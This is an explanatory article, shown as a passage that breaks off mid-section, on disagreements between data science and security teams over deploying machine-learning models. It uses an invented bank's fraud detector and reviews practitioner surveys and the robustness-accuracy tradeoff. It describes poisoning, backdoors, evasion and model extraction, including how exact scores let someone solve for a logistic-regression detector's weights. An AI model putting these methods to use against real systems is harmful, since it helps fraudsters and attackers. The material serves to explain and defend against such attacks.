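# Why data science and security teams disagree over deploying machine-learning models

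## What does each team want from a model?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deploying one means using it on live data, and in most organisations two teams have a stake in that step. The data science team builds, trains and tunes the model. The security team protects the organisation's systems and responds to attacks on them. They often disagree about whether a model is ready, largely because data scientists look at how well it predicts on ordinary data, while security staff look at how someone could attack it, which is the subject of a research field called adversarial machine learning. Protecting a model can make it slower and less accurate, and can take time and money, so the two teams can't work independently.

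The example here is an invented bank whose fraud detector checks every card payment and decides whether to block it. Real fraud detectors protect a lot of money. *Foe for Fraud* (2025), a study of attacks on them, cites an estimate that credit card fraud losses in the United Kingdom were £574.2 million in 2020.

### From payment records to a test score

The bank starts by collecting past payments. Its system follows the general design that *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes for card-fraud detection. Each payment has raw features, such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country. The bank also computes aggregated features from the history of the card and the payment terminal, such as the amount spent on the card in the past week. It then labels each payment "genuine" or "fraud", based on customers' complaints and its investigators' findings.

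Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model gives every new payment a score between 0 and 1, and the bank blocks the payment if the score passes a threshold. Hand-written rules run alongside the model. Investigators see only the few payments that look most suspicious.

Before release, the data science team runs the model on labelled payments that it kept out of training. Suppose there are 100,000 of them, 500 of which were fraud:

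| | Model blocks | Model lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 100 |
| Genuine | 200 | 99,300 |

Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly, is (400 + 99,300) / 100,000, or 99.7%. Precision, the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent, is 400 / 600, or about 67%. Recall, the share of fraudulent payments that the model blocks, is 400 / 500, or 80%.

Accuracy is misleading here because a model that blocked nothing would be 99.5% accurate. Fraud teams therefore care more about precision and recall, which depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more genuine payments. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this tradeoff at every threshold, with recall on one axis and the share of genuine payments blocked on the other. The area under the curve is the probability that a random fraud gets a higher score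 than a random genuine payment. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

Such figures are standard in data science. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers and found that automated evaluation was ubiquitous among them, typically using figures like these. The researchers add that these figures have no bearing on whether an attacker can fool the model.

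To see why, write accuracy out in full. If f(x) is the model's answer for payment x and y is the correct label, accuracy is

(1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is an average over n payments, and it estimates how often the model will be right on the next payment, provided that the next payment comes from the same source as the test sample. Precision, recall and the area under the curve rest on the same condition. Honest customers more or less meet it. A thief who knows that there is a detector does not, because he goes looking for payments that the model gets wrong, and it is no obstacle to him that such payments are rare in the bank's records. Say the model passes every purchase under £50 from a gift-card shop between three and four in the morning. The test sample might contain three such purchases, all genuine. The model then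 has a perfect record on them, the 99.7% is untouched, and a thief can send every payment he makes through the gap.

### The same pipeline with an opponent in it

A security team starts with the places where outsiders can reach the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the bank, these include the payment form and the merchant's terminal. Less obvious points include the complaints procedure (because complaints become labels), the outside suppliers of data and code, and the interface that returns the detector's answers.

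A list of weaknesses is of little use without a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. Lunghi and colleagues write one for card fraud. The thief wants his payments to pass as genuine. He picks the amount and other details of the transaction, but he cannot alter the fixed features of the card. He generally does not know the aggregated features either, because he would need the history of the card and the terminal. He cannot practise without risk, because each experiment is a real attempt at fraud, his supply of cards is limited, and the bank may block any of them. His task is easier in one respect than that of the attackers in most research, who alter images and must keep the change invisible to people. Hardly anyone will look at his payment, so it doesn't have to look normal to a person.

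How much such a thief knows about the model is debatable. Security people usually assume that secrets will get out, a rule known as "no security through obscurity". Lunghi and colleagues relax this rule by assuming that the thief may know how the bank constructs its features but doesn't know the model's weights. They argue that stealing weights takes too much effort per bank to become a widespread threat. This seems reasonable for a thief at a payment terminal, but less so if the bank gives the weights away, a possibility discussed below.

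Once the security team has a threat model, it can go through the pipeline stage by stage. NIST's (2025) taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker must control.

Poisoning comes first, during data collection and training. The attacker needs control over part of the training data, and sometimes over its labels. At the bank, a gang might open accounts, make many small payments in an unusual pattern, and never dispute them. The bank files the payments as genuine, and the next version of the model learns to treat the pattern as safe. The bank has to keep retraining because fraud changes over time. Retraining can stop old tricks from working, but it also lets an attacker introduce poisoned data. NIST considers poisoning hard to mount in practice. The documented cases it lists, including a campaign of millions of emails aimed at Gmail's spam filter, depended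 on models that their owners updated continuously.

Poisoning meant to ruin the model for everyone is easy to notice, because accuracy and recall drop and the data science team's ordinary monitoring usually picks it up. Targeted poisoning changes the outcome for only a handful of chosen inputs, so it would barely change the table of counts above. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned data train the model to react to a particular trigger, which the attacker later puts into a live input. The attacker therefore has to influence both the training data and what the model receives in use.

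In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a live model so that the model misclassifies it. He must be able to choose at least some of the input. If he can see the model's scores, he can tell whether each change brought him closer, but if he sees only a yes or no, he has to search along the boundary between the two answers by trial and error. According to NIST, recent methods that use only the model's replies typically succeed in fewer than 1,000 queries. A researcher with a test account can easily make that many, but a fraudster who needs stolen cards to make queries would have to use a lot of them.

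A thief can avoid most of those queries by training a substitute model, working out evasions on it and then trying them on the bank. *Foe for Fraud* tested this on real card-transaction datasets and found that models trained on such tables are vulnerable to these transferred attacks, as well as to attacks by someone who cannot see inside the model. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that many criminals could do the same, because training a substitute requires labelled transaction data, which banks keep private. The two positions are compatible, because the experiments are good evidence that the weakness exists but much weaker evidence of how many people could exploit it.

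Evasion is also what the security team's own version of accuracy is about. The 99.7% in the example is clean accuracy, the share of ordinary, unattacked test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack of stated strength. If S(x) is the set of versions of payment x that the threat model allows the attacker to produce, robust accuracy is

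(1/n) Σ min 1[f(x′) = yᵢ], taking the minimum over every x′ in S(xᵢ).

For robust accuracy, an input counts as correct only if the model gets every permitted version of it right. The unchanged input is always one of those versions, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Suppose that, for 300 of the 400 frauds the bank caught, the thief could have kept the score below the threshold by choosing another amount or merchant, while honest customers change nothing. Recall under attack, or robust recall, is then 20%, down from 80%. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.7% to 99.4%, because genuine payments make up nearly the whole sample. Having no detector would give slightly higher accuracy. Robust recall is therefore the figure to ask for in fraud detection. It depends partly on who runs the test, because testers usually cannot try every permitted version of a fraud. They run an attack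 and count the frauds that get through, and a better attack may find more. NIST notes that many published defences seemed to work against weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones. Adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to fool it, has held up better, though it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Copying the model also takes place in live use. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little it can require. Take logistic regression, a simple and common type of model. Its score is

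p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w holds one weight for each feature and β is a constant. Rearranged, this becomes ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Anyone who knows the input x and sees the exact score p therefore has one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them all. For a detector with 30 features that means 31 queries. On Amazon's prediction service the same method, applied to a model with ten possible answers instead of two, took 650 queries, 70 seconds and about seven US cents. (The researchers had trained the victim model themselves, in their own account.)

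More complicated models are harder to copy exactly, but NIST points out that an attacker can still build one that performs about as well, often as a step towards another attack. For a fraud detector, that attack is evasion. With a copy on his own computer, a thief can practise getting past the detector as often as he likes without losing a card, which removes the main difficulty he faces in Lunghi and colleagues' threat model.

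The same access to live answers can leak the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already holds a record finds out whether the model trained on it. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it sees, so one simple method is to conclude that a record was in the training set if the model's error on it is below a set level. Other attacks try to reconstruct the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that one bank wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models but had no plan for doing so.

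Evasion, copying and leakage can all happen while the bank's software works as its programmers intended. The thief who finds the gift-card gap has used the payment system like any other customer, and there is no faulty line of code to repair. Ordinary attacks target the software around the model, through a stolen password, malware on a server or an unpatched database, and NIST leaves those to conventional cybersecurity.

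Practitioners sometimes confuse attacks made through a model's inputs with break-ins to the systems around it. Mink and colleagues interviewed someone whose company offered its models through a public interface, and who believed that only an attacker deep in the company's back end could evade them. Access to the public interface was probably enough. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since an intruder who reaches the training data can poison it, and one who copies the weights no longer needs to query the model. Passwords and patches are therefore necessary for protecting a model, but they don't stop a customer from attacking it with well-chosen inputs.

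### Two requests for the next release

The bank's data science team now wants two changes to the detector, and the security team objects to both. The first is a new data source, a field in which the online shop reports how long the buyer has had an account there. The second is for the detector to return its exact score to the shop, which currently receives only "block" or "allow".

The best argument for the new field is that it helps the detector catch more fraud. On the held-back payments, recall rises from 80% to 86% with no loss of precision, so the detector catches 30 more of every 500 frauds. Fraud also keeps changing, and a detector that gets no new information will become less effective.

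The security team's best answer is that the data scientists measured the 86% on records that nobody yet had a reason to falsify. Once the field affects decisions, a criminal who runs a shop, or has broken into one, can write whatever he wants in it, and what he writes will reach the live model today and the training data next month. This objection applies to that source, not to new data in general. A feature the bank computed from its own records, which thieves can neither see nor easily set, would probably make evasion harder.

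The data scientists want the scores because a yes or no throws information away. A shop might ask the buyer for a second password at 0.4 and refuse the sale at 0.9. Shops differ in how much risk they can bear, so the bank cannot choose one threshold that suits them all. The request is not unusual, since the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence values when Tramèr and colleagues examined them.

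The security team replies that a dishonest merchant could then use its account to copy the detector. The merchant does not know the aggregated features, so it cannot solve for all the weights at once. But if the detector is a logistic regression, the merchant can send two payments on the same card that differ only in the amount. As long as the card's history features hardly change between the two payments, the merchant can work out the weight on the amount from the change in ln(p / (1 − p)). It can find the weights on the other fields it controls in the same way, and those are the weights a thief needs.

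Returning only "block" or "allow" would protect the model less than the security team might hope. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models that returned only labels. They needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. A hundredfold increase would turn 31 queries into 3,100, which only a large shop could hide in its normal traffic. Limits on queries also make copying harder, but NIST warns that a determined and well-funded attacker can get round them.

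Some firms settle the question before anyone makes these arguments. An analyst told Mink and colleagues that accuracy matters so much to a bank, which does not want to lose money, that "the security guys need to adopt, not the modelers". The invented bank knows that refusing the new field means catching 30 fewer frauds in every 500, but it doesn't know how many criminals would open a shop to study its detector.

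## What have studies of companies found?

Researchers who questioned people at real companies often found that the two teams did not argue as they do at the invented bank. This was because the people building models had not thought about attacks on them and had little to do with the security team. The studies are small, and most of their evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, so they are more useful for explaining why models went unprotected than for estimating how many are unprotected in 2026.

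### Whom the researchers asked

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft came closest to hearing both sides. At each of 28 organisations, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in fields the researchers considered security-sensitive, such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. The researchers left out start-ups and chose organisations whose machine-learning work was fairly mature. If anything, these organisations should be better protected than the average company.

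Although the interviews covered both sides, the findings count organisations and quote individuals without showing how often a developer and a security person from the same organisation gave different answers. In some organisations the two interviewees belonged to the same team, and in others one person did both jobs.

Later studies mostly looked at the people who build models. Mink and colleagues recruited 21 interviewees through the freelancing site Upwork and paid each of them $89 for a 90-minute interview. Their advertisement did not mention security or privacy, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in either. The interviewees were data scientists and engineers, so the study's evidence about security teams is secondhand. Recruiting through Upwork may also have exaggerated the distance between the teams, because someone hired for a single project has less reason than a permanent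 employee to know the security staff.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. They asked each person to draw the system they worked on and mark where an attack might enter. Two multinationals had refused to take part after assessing the risk, so the study doesn't cover large companies. Some of the companies studied had fewer than ten employees and are very unlikely to have had a separate security team.

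Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, ran an online survey instead. Of the 1,471 people who opened it between July and October 2020, 94 finished it, and the researchers removed the students, which left 83. Nobody received any payment, and the introduction told people what the survey was about. Those who stayed to the end were probably more interested in security than most of their colleagues, so the low awareness that the survey found may still be an overestimate. (A survey for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) had a larger sample, of 139 practitioners.)

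The latest of these studies, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12 professionals with backgrounds in security, privacy and machine learning. The researchers advertised the survey with posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity in March 2023, three years before the paper's date, and on a message board that connects students at their university with its alumni. They acknowledge that 12 people found in these two places cannot represent a whole industry. They also mistakenly describe Boenisch and colleagues' survey of 83 people as interviews with 72.

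Recent expert consultations don't fill the gap. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers at RAND and the AI security company Irregular invited 30 senior people to an initial interview but held five interviews, only one of them with someone from industry. They were looking for ideas for research projects, not studying how data scientists and security staff in the same company get along.

### How many models were unprotected?

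Siva Kumar and colleagues say in their paper's introduction that 25 of 28 organisations (89%) lacked the right tools to secure their models, but their findings give 22 of 25 (88%). The second figure leaves out three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily. Only three organisations said that they secured their models, so the first figure probably counts the government bodies as unprotected. The percentages are nearly the same, but only the second is based entirely on satisfactory answers.

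The paper has other small errors. Its table of organisation types adds up to 29, and so does its table of the attacks that organisations feared most, although each organisation could pick only one. These errors don't change the general picture, but they are a reason not to rely on the study's exact percentages. Staffing, a rougher measure of commitment, also fits that picture, as only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

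Three years later, Mink and colleagues interviewed people who build models and found much the same. Only one interviewee had implemented any defence against attacks on models, and nearly half did not know that such attacks were a field of study. Only one tested models for these weaknesses before release, and none monitored for attacks afterwards.

Some interviewees did try to break their models or look at them again later. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could find an input that made the model fail. This resembles a security test, although a few colleagues typing in odd inputs will miss most of what a systematic search would find. Another interviewee's team occasionally compared its current data with the previous month's. That might reveal clumsy poisoning, but probably not a thief who chose his payments carefully.

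Defences are also hard to count. Eight of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 interviewees described something that would make an attack on their model more difficult, but they had often introduced it for another reason. One company retrained its model on inputs that had produced low-confidence outputs, in order to improve it. Others had a person check the model's output. A count of only deliberate defences would class these companies as undefended, even though their measures might protect them. Nine of the 15 believed that techniques they already used worked as defences, but the researchers did not test this.

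### Was it only the data scientists who lacked knowledge?

Data scientists may never have learned about these attacks, whereas security staff may have. The claim about data scientists has good support. In Boenisch and colleagues' survey, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks that the questionnaire described, which included evasion and poisoning.

Respondents who considered security more important did not seem to know much more about it. Of the 83 respondents, 54 rated securing their models as important or very important. The researchers compared each respondent's rating with an awareness score, based on how familiar the person was with a set of attacks and defences. The correlation was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. Some people may have called security important because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Years of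 experience with machine learning had a stronger relationship with awareness, at 0.36, while level of degree had no detectable effect.

Mink and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Their interviewees kept learning because the field moves quickly, but they learned what a project, employer or client required. Security training at work was about passwords and phishing. One interviewee had taken security certificates to reassure big clients, but the researchers knew of no certificate in defending models that a client could have asked for. The few interviewees who had come across model security at university could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms.

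The evidence for the supposition about security staff is weaker. A security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that phishing and malware were the main threats, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts also assumed that Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch, popular libraries of ready-made code for building models, were secure against such attacks and had already been tested against them. The researchers suggest that analysts carried this assumption over from ordinary software, where people expect a library from Google or Facebook to have been tested for security.

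The mistake is understandable but serious. The invented bank's fraud detector passes early-morning purchases from gift-card shops because of what it learned from the bank's records. A library with no faults in its code would train exactly the same model. Checking that the library is sound and up to date is useful, but it tells an analyst nothing about this gap in the detector.

None of the data scientists in Mink and colleagues' study knew of any existing tool for defending models. Several said that, if they needed one, they would look in the libraries and cloud services they already used. Some analysts likewise believed that the library already included this protection. The most realistic remark on this in Siva Kumar and colleagues' paper comes from a machine-learning engineer, who did not expect any system to be immune and wanted to know the worst that could happen if someone fooled it.

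Kakkad and colleagues tried to test whether a person's background affects their concern about attacks on models. They report that people with experience or education in security, or education in privacy, were more concerned, but that people with a background in machine learning were not. Their statistics do not support this result, though it would fit the usual picture of the two teams.

What they tested was how relevant people considered security to be to machine learning, which is not quite the same as concern. These are the answers, divided by whether people had any education in security:

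| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but no interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education in security | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No education in security | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which measures how surprising such a table would be if education made no difference. The test involves listing every possible table with the same row and column totals, ten in this case, and calculating the probability of each. The p-value is the probability of the observed table plus the probabilities of all other tables that are no more likely. Researchers customarily count a p-value under 0.05 as evidence of a link.

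Kakkad and colleagues reported only the probability of the observed table, which is 0.035. Three other tables are even less likely, and adding their probabilities brings the p-value to 0.07. The error matters far more when there are many possible tables, because then each one is improbable, including those that show no pattern. For experience in security, the paper reports 0.017, but the full sum is 0.80. For education in privacy, it reports 0.001, but its own formula gives about 0.18, and the full sum is 0.73.

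After this correction, the p-values for education in machine learning and education in security are almost the same, at about 0.07. (The heading of the relevant table gives a different question number, but its value matches the one the paper reports for machine-learning education.) The answers lean the opposite way from the paper's conclusion. Only one of the seven people with an education in security called it extremely relevant, compared with three of the five without. Three of the four people with an education in machine learning called it extremely relevant, compared with one of the eight without. Twelve people are too few to support the opposite conclusion, but these answers don't show that security people worry more about models than data scientists do.

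Bieringer and colleagues also saw no clear division. Of two interviewees at cybersecurity companies, one had designed the company's system with the standard attacks in mind, while the other could not yet imagine how evasion would work in real life. Another interviewee, who claimed no knowledge of security, correctly explained how a customer could copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and collecting the answers.

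### What did companies reward?

Knowledge alone would not have been enough, because most respondents worked for companies that did not list security among their goals for machine learning. Bieringer and colleagues asked which goals were on each company's checklist. Of the 14 people who answered, 13 said performance was on it and six said security was. Companies could list several goals, so the answers don't show that they ranked performance above security.

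Lack of time had a similar effect in Mink and colleagues' interviews. An engineer with 14 years' experience said that companies squeezed projects into such short periods that there was "no time nor energy" for defences. Another interviewee pointed out that people would need time to understand the defences before building any. A data scientist in defence intelligence thought that proper protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. That is one person's guess, from a field with unusually determined opponents, but such a figure would probably deter a small firm.

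Some defences lower a model's accuracy. About two-thirds of Kakkad and colleagues' respondents said security measures would affect accuracy most, and fewer named speed or general performance. Mink and colleagues heard different views on whether a company should accept the loss. The analyst who wanted "the security guys" to adapt was talking about a bank. The engineer who complained about deadlines thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the project would otherwise collapse.

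These two answers conflict less than they seem to. The analyst was thinking of a loss of revenue that was certain, and the engineer of a threat big enough to ruin everything. If the bank were presented with the same threat, it might well give up some accuracy. Both were also predicting what other people would say. Only one interviewee had ever implemented a defence, so hardly anyone in the study can have seen a defence make a real model less accurate.

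The data scientist in defence intelligence was an exception to much of this, being the only interviewee who remembered an assignment that explicitly covered attacks on models and the only one with colleagues who considered themselves experts in the subject. The reason given was that the team saw such attacks all the time. Even so, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to convince the private companies that supplied its data that the danger was real. This is only one case, but it suggests that frequent attacks can lead a team to treat defending against them as part of its job, even when the customer's specification doesn't mention it.

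### Contact and responsibility

Several people interviewed by Mink and colleagues had no connection with their company's security staff. One, a data science manager in banking, described the security team as "relatively isolated" and said the two teams had never worked on a project together. The manager was not very worried about attacks on models, because the security team would be the first line of defence. But the bank's clients could send inputs to its models and see the outputs. A dishonest client could use that access to try to extract data, and a security team that had never worked on the models would have had little reason to look for such attempts.

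Data scientists were often just as far removed from the engineers who supplied their data. One didn't know whether the data engineers took any security precautions, and one data engineer knew little about the models that colleagues would build. This matters for poisoning, which enters through one team's work and damages another's. Several interviewees assumed their data was safe because it was internal, without knowing whether anyone had protected it.

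Microsoft's history, as Siva Kumar and colleagues describe it, gives some reason to hope that regular contact between the two teams would solve the problem. After a computer worm called Code Red struck its server software in 2001, the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known bugs. This work led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for finding flaws before release. The number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and its successor, Vista. However, this account comes from people at Microsoft, and much else changed between the two products, so the closer contact may not explain the drop.

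Contact between the teams may not be enough for machine learning, because teams that meet regularly can still each assume that someone else is responsible for the model. All 28 organisations in Siva Kumar and colleagues' study knew the Security Development Lifecycle, but most lacked tools for protecting models. In some, the developer and the security person were on the same team or were the same person, although the paper does not report whether those organisations did any better. Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had security teams that inspected their systems, but those teams tested the infrastructure and not the model's behaviour.

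Practitioners often assumed that protecting models was not their job. When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible, one data scientist said that nobody was. Others named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff or the owner of the company, whether or not those people knew anything about machine learning. Only one interviewee reported a dedicated team. Four of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 interviewees also placed the responsibility elsewhere, for instance with a client or with "the other teams". In Siva Kumar and colleagues' study, 10 of the 28 organisations rented their machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply models that could withstand attack.

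Boenisch and colleagues found no clear relationship between a company's size and who was responsible for securing its models. Most of their respondents worked for companies with more than 200 employees. With 83 people spread over many sizes of company, the study could easily have missed a relationship.

Some people did the work without being told to. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right, and others spoke of a personal code of honour. Such initiative is admirable, but it is a poor basis for running a bank's fraud detector. A conscientious employee can clean a dataset alone, but he cannot give himself a month to test the model or decide on the company's behalf that the model should catch fewer frauds.

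### Is "conflict" the right word?

The studies point to four causes: companies measured success by performance and delivery dates, people on both teams lacked knowledge, the teams had little contact, and nobody was responsible for the problem. The causes are hard to separate because they appear together, sometimes in one interview. The engineer who had no time for defences also said they were the security programmer's job. The analyst who would not give up accuracy for a bank believed the security or IT staff already dealt with these issues, and had never come across security in a machine-learning course.

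None of the five studies tested the effect of removing a single cause of the disagreement, so which cause matters most is still a matter of judgement. If a company trained all its data scientists in attacks on models, they would know what to test for, but they would have the same deadline and no instruction to test. If it instead made someone responsible for the security of its models, that person could demand a test, but might find that neither team knew how to run one. Introducing the teams to each other would be the easiest change, but probably the least effective on its own. The lack of someone responsible for security seems the most likely to keep the other causes in place, because nobody then has the job of arranging training or asking for time to test.

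Of the four causes, only the difference in what counts as success is a conflict in the ordinary sense. A conflict also requires each team to know roughly what the other wants. The bank manager whose security team lived in a separate world relied on that team, perhaps for something it did not know it was supposed to do, and was not in a dispute with it. The published interviews contain many explanations for why nobody had defended a model, but hardly any evidence of data scientists refusing a security team's request.

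The interviewees described something closer to neglect than conflict, but the neglect consistently favours accuracy and timely delivery over security. A company that promotes people for delivering accurate models on time, and makes no one responsible for protecting the models from attack, has in effect decided to give up no accuracy or time for security. These interests are opposed even if nobody has argued about them.

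More contact could therefore also produce more arguments, at least at first. If the invented bank's security team had never heard of the new data field, the data scientists would have added it and released the model on schedule, and nobody would have objected. The dispute began when someone in security understood what a dishonest shop could do with the field. In a company like those that Mink and colleagues describe, a first dispute like this might be a sign of progress.

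The analyst who refused to lose accuracy and the engineer who thought customers would accept the loss were both answering a hypothetical question. Neither gave a figure for how much a defence would reduce accuracy or how likely an attack was, so it is unclear whether an argument between them would be productive.

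## Does making a model robust cost accuracy?

Making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on the data, the training method and the strength of the attack. Researchers have measured the loss mostly on models that classify pictures, because a small change to a picture is easy to define. Most of the figures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, and ImageNet, which has larger labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. These figures are only a rough guide to how much accuracy a fraud detector would lose, but the reasons for the loss apply to it too.

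### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss L is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), taking the maximum over every change δ that alters no number in xᵢ by more than ε

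In a digital picture, each colour value runs from 0 to 255. Researchers usually set ε at 8 of these units for CIFAR-10 and at 4 for ImageNet, and people hardly notice changes that small.

Nobody can try every permitted change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and most of them have 17 permitted settings. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, searched for a bad change with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). It works like this:

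1. Add a random change within the limit to the picture.
2. Run the model forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has passed the limit back to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
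6. Update the model's weights using the altered picture and its original, correct label.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))],

where ∇ₓL is the gradient and Π pulls values back inside the limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8. A colour value of 100 could therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it started at 105 and the gradient kept pointing upwards, it would move to 107 and then to 109, and the method would pull it back to 108.

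Adversarial training takes one forward and backward pass through the model for each attack step and another for the weight update. With seven attack steps, each update takes about eight passes instead of the one in ordinary training, so a model that used to train in a day takes about eight days.

Using a single large attack step would cut this to two passes but is less reliable. Mądry and colleagues found that, when the limit on attack size was large, networks trained this way learned to resist the one-step attack but had no resistance to PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR. At the smallest attack size, a one-step method reached 22.7% robust accuracy and a ten-step method reached 23.8%. At the largest, the one-step method fell to zero and the ten-step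 method to 4.1%.

Robust models also need to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every picture, even though ordinary training had produced accurate models of the same size. Training for longer doesn't always help. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robust accuracy on test pictures peaked partway through training and then dropped significantly. A team therefore has to attack its model repeatedly during training to know when to stop, which makes the computing more expensive.

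### An example where the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple problem in which no model can be both very accurate and robust. Every example belongs to class +1 or class −1, with equal odds. It has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +η for class +1 and −η for class −1.

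Suppose there are 900 weak features and η is 0.1. The sign of any one of them matches the class only 54% of the time, but when a model averages all 900, most of the randomness cancels out. For class +1, the average is centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033. It has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations below 0.1, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way will rely on this average more than on the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

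Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2, which is twice η. For an example of class +1, the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each weak feature. Their average is then centred on −0.1, and a model that relies on it is right about 0.1% of the time. No single weak feature looks odd, because each one naturally varies by much more than 0.2. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign, so a model that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

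A cleverer model might combine the two kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit for every possible model. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and the model is wrong on a share e of clean examples, its robust accuracy is at most

p / (1 − p) · e.

To see why, consider whether the strong feature and the weak ones point to the same class. The attack reverses the weak features and leaves the strong one alone, so it swaps the proportions:

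| | Strong and weak features agree | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 95% | 5% |
| Attacked examples | 5% | 95% |

When the features disagree, the weak ones are right if the example is clean, and the strong one is right if it has been attacked. The model cannot tell which is the case, because an attacked example of one class looks just like an unusual clean example of the other. Say it follows the strong feature in a share q of disagreements. That adds 0.05q to its errors on clean examples and 0.95q to its robust accuracy, so each percentage point of clean accuracy that it gives up buys 19 points of robust accuracy. (It could also get some agreeing examples wrong on purpose, but that would cost more and gain less.)

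A model with 99% clean accuracy has an error of 1%, so q can be at most 0.2 and robust accuracy at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. The limit on robust accuracy rises to 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and to 95% when clean accuracy is 95%. The model that uses only the strong feature reaches this last limit. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they depend on the problem, not on how well the model has learned it.

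Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real pictures by training simple models to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training used even pixels that were only weakly related to the answer, while adversarial training ignored them. On the training pictures, clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack rose from 13.7% to 76.1%. (Their figures for the test pictures must contain an error, because they put the second model's robust accuracy above its clean accuracy.)

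They also trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks of three sizes. An ordinary network had 92.2% clean accuracy, and these were the results for the others:

| Largest change to a colour value | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy of the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
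| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

The loss of clean accuracy grows from 2.6 points to 12.6 as the attack gets stronger, so two data scientists could give very different figures for the same network and both be right. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, training against a weak attack did not reduce clean accuracy. With very few training examples, it improved clean accuracy because the altered pictures worked as extra data.

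### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Adversarial training in its basic form has no setting for the balance between the two goals, apart from the size of the attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one in a method called TRADES. They began by splitting a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

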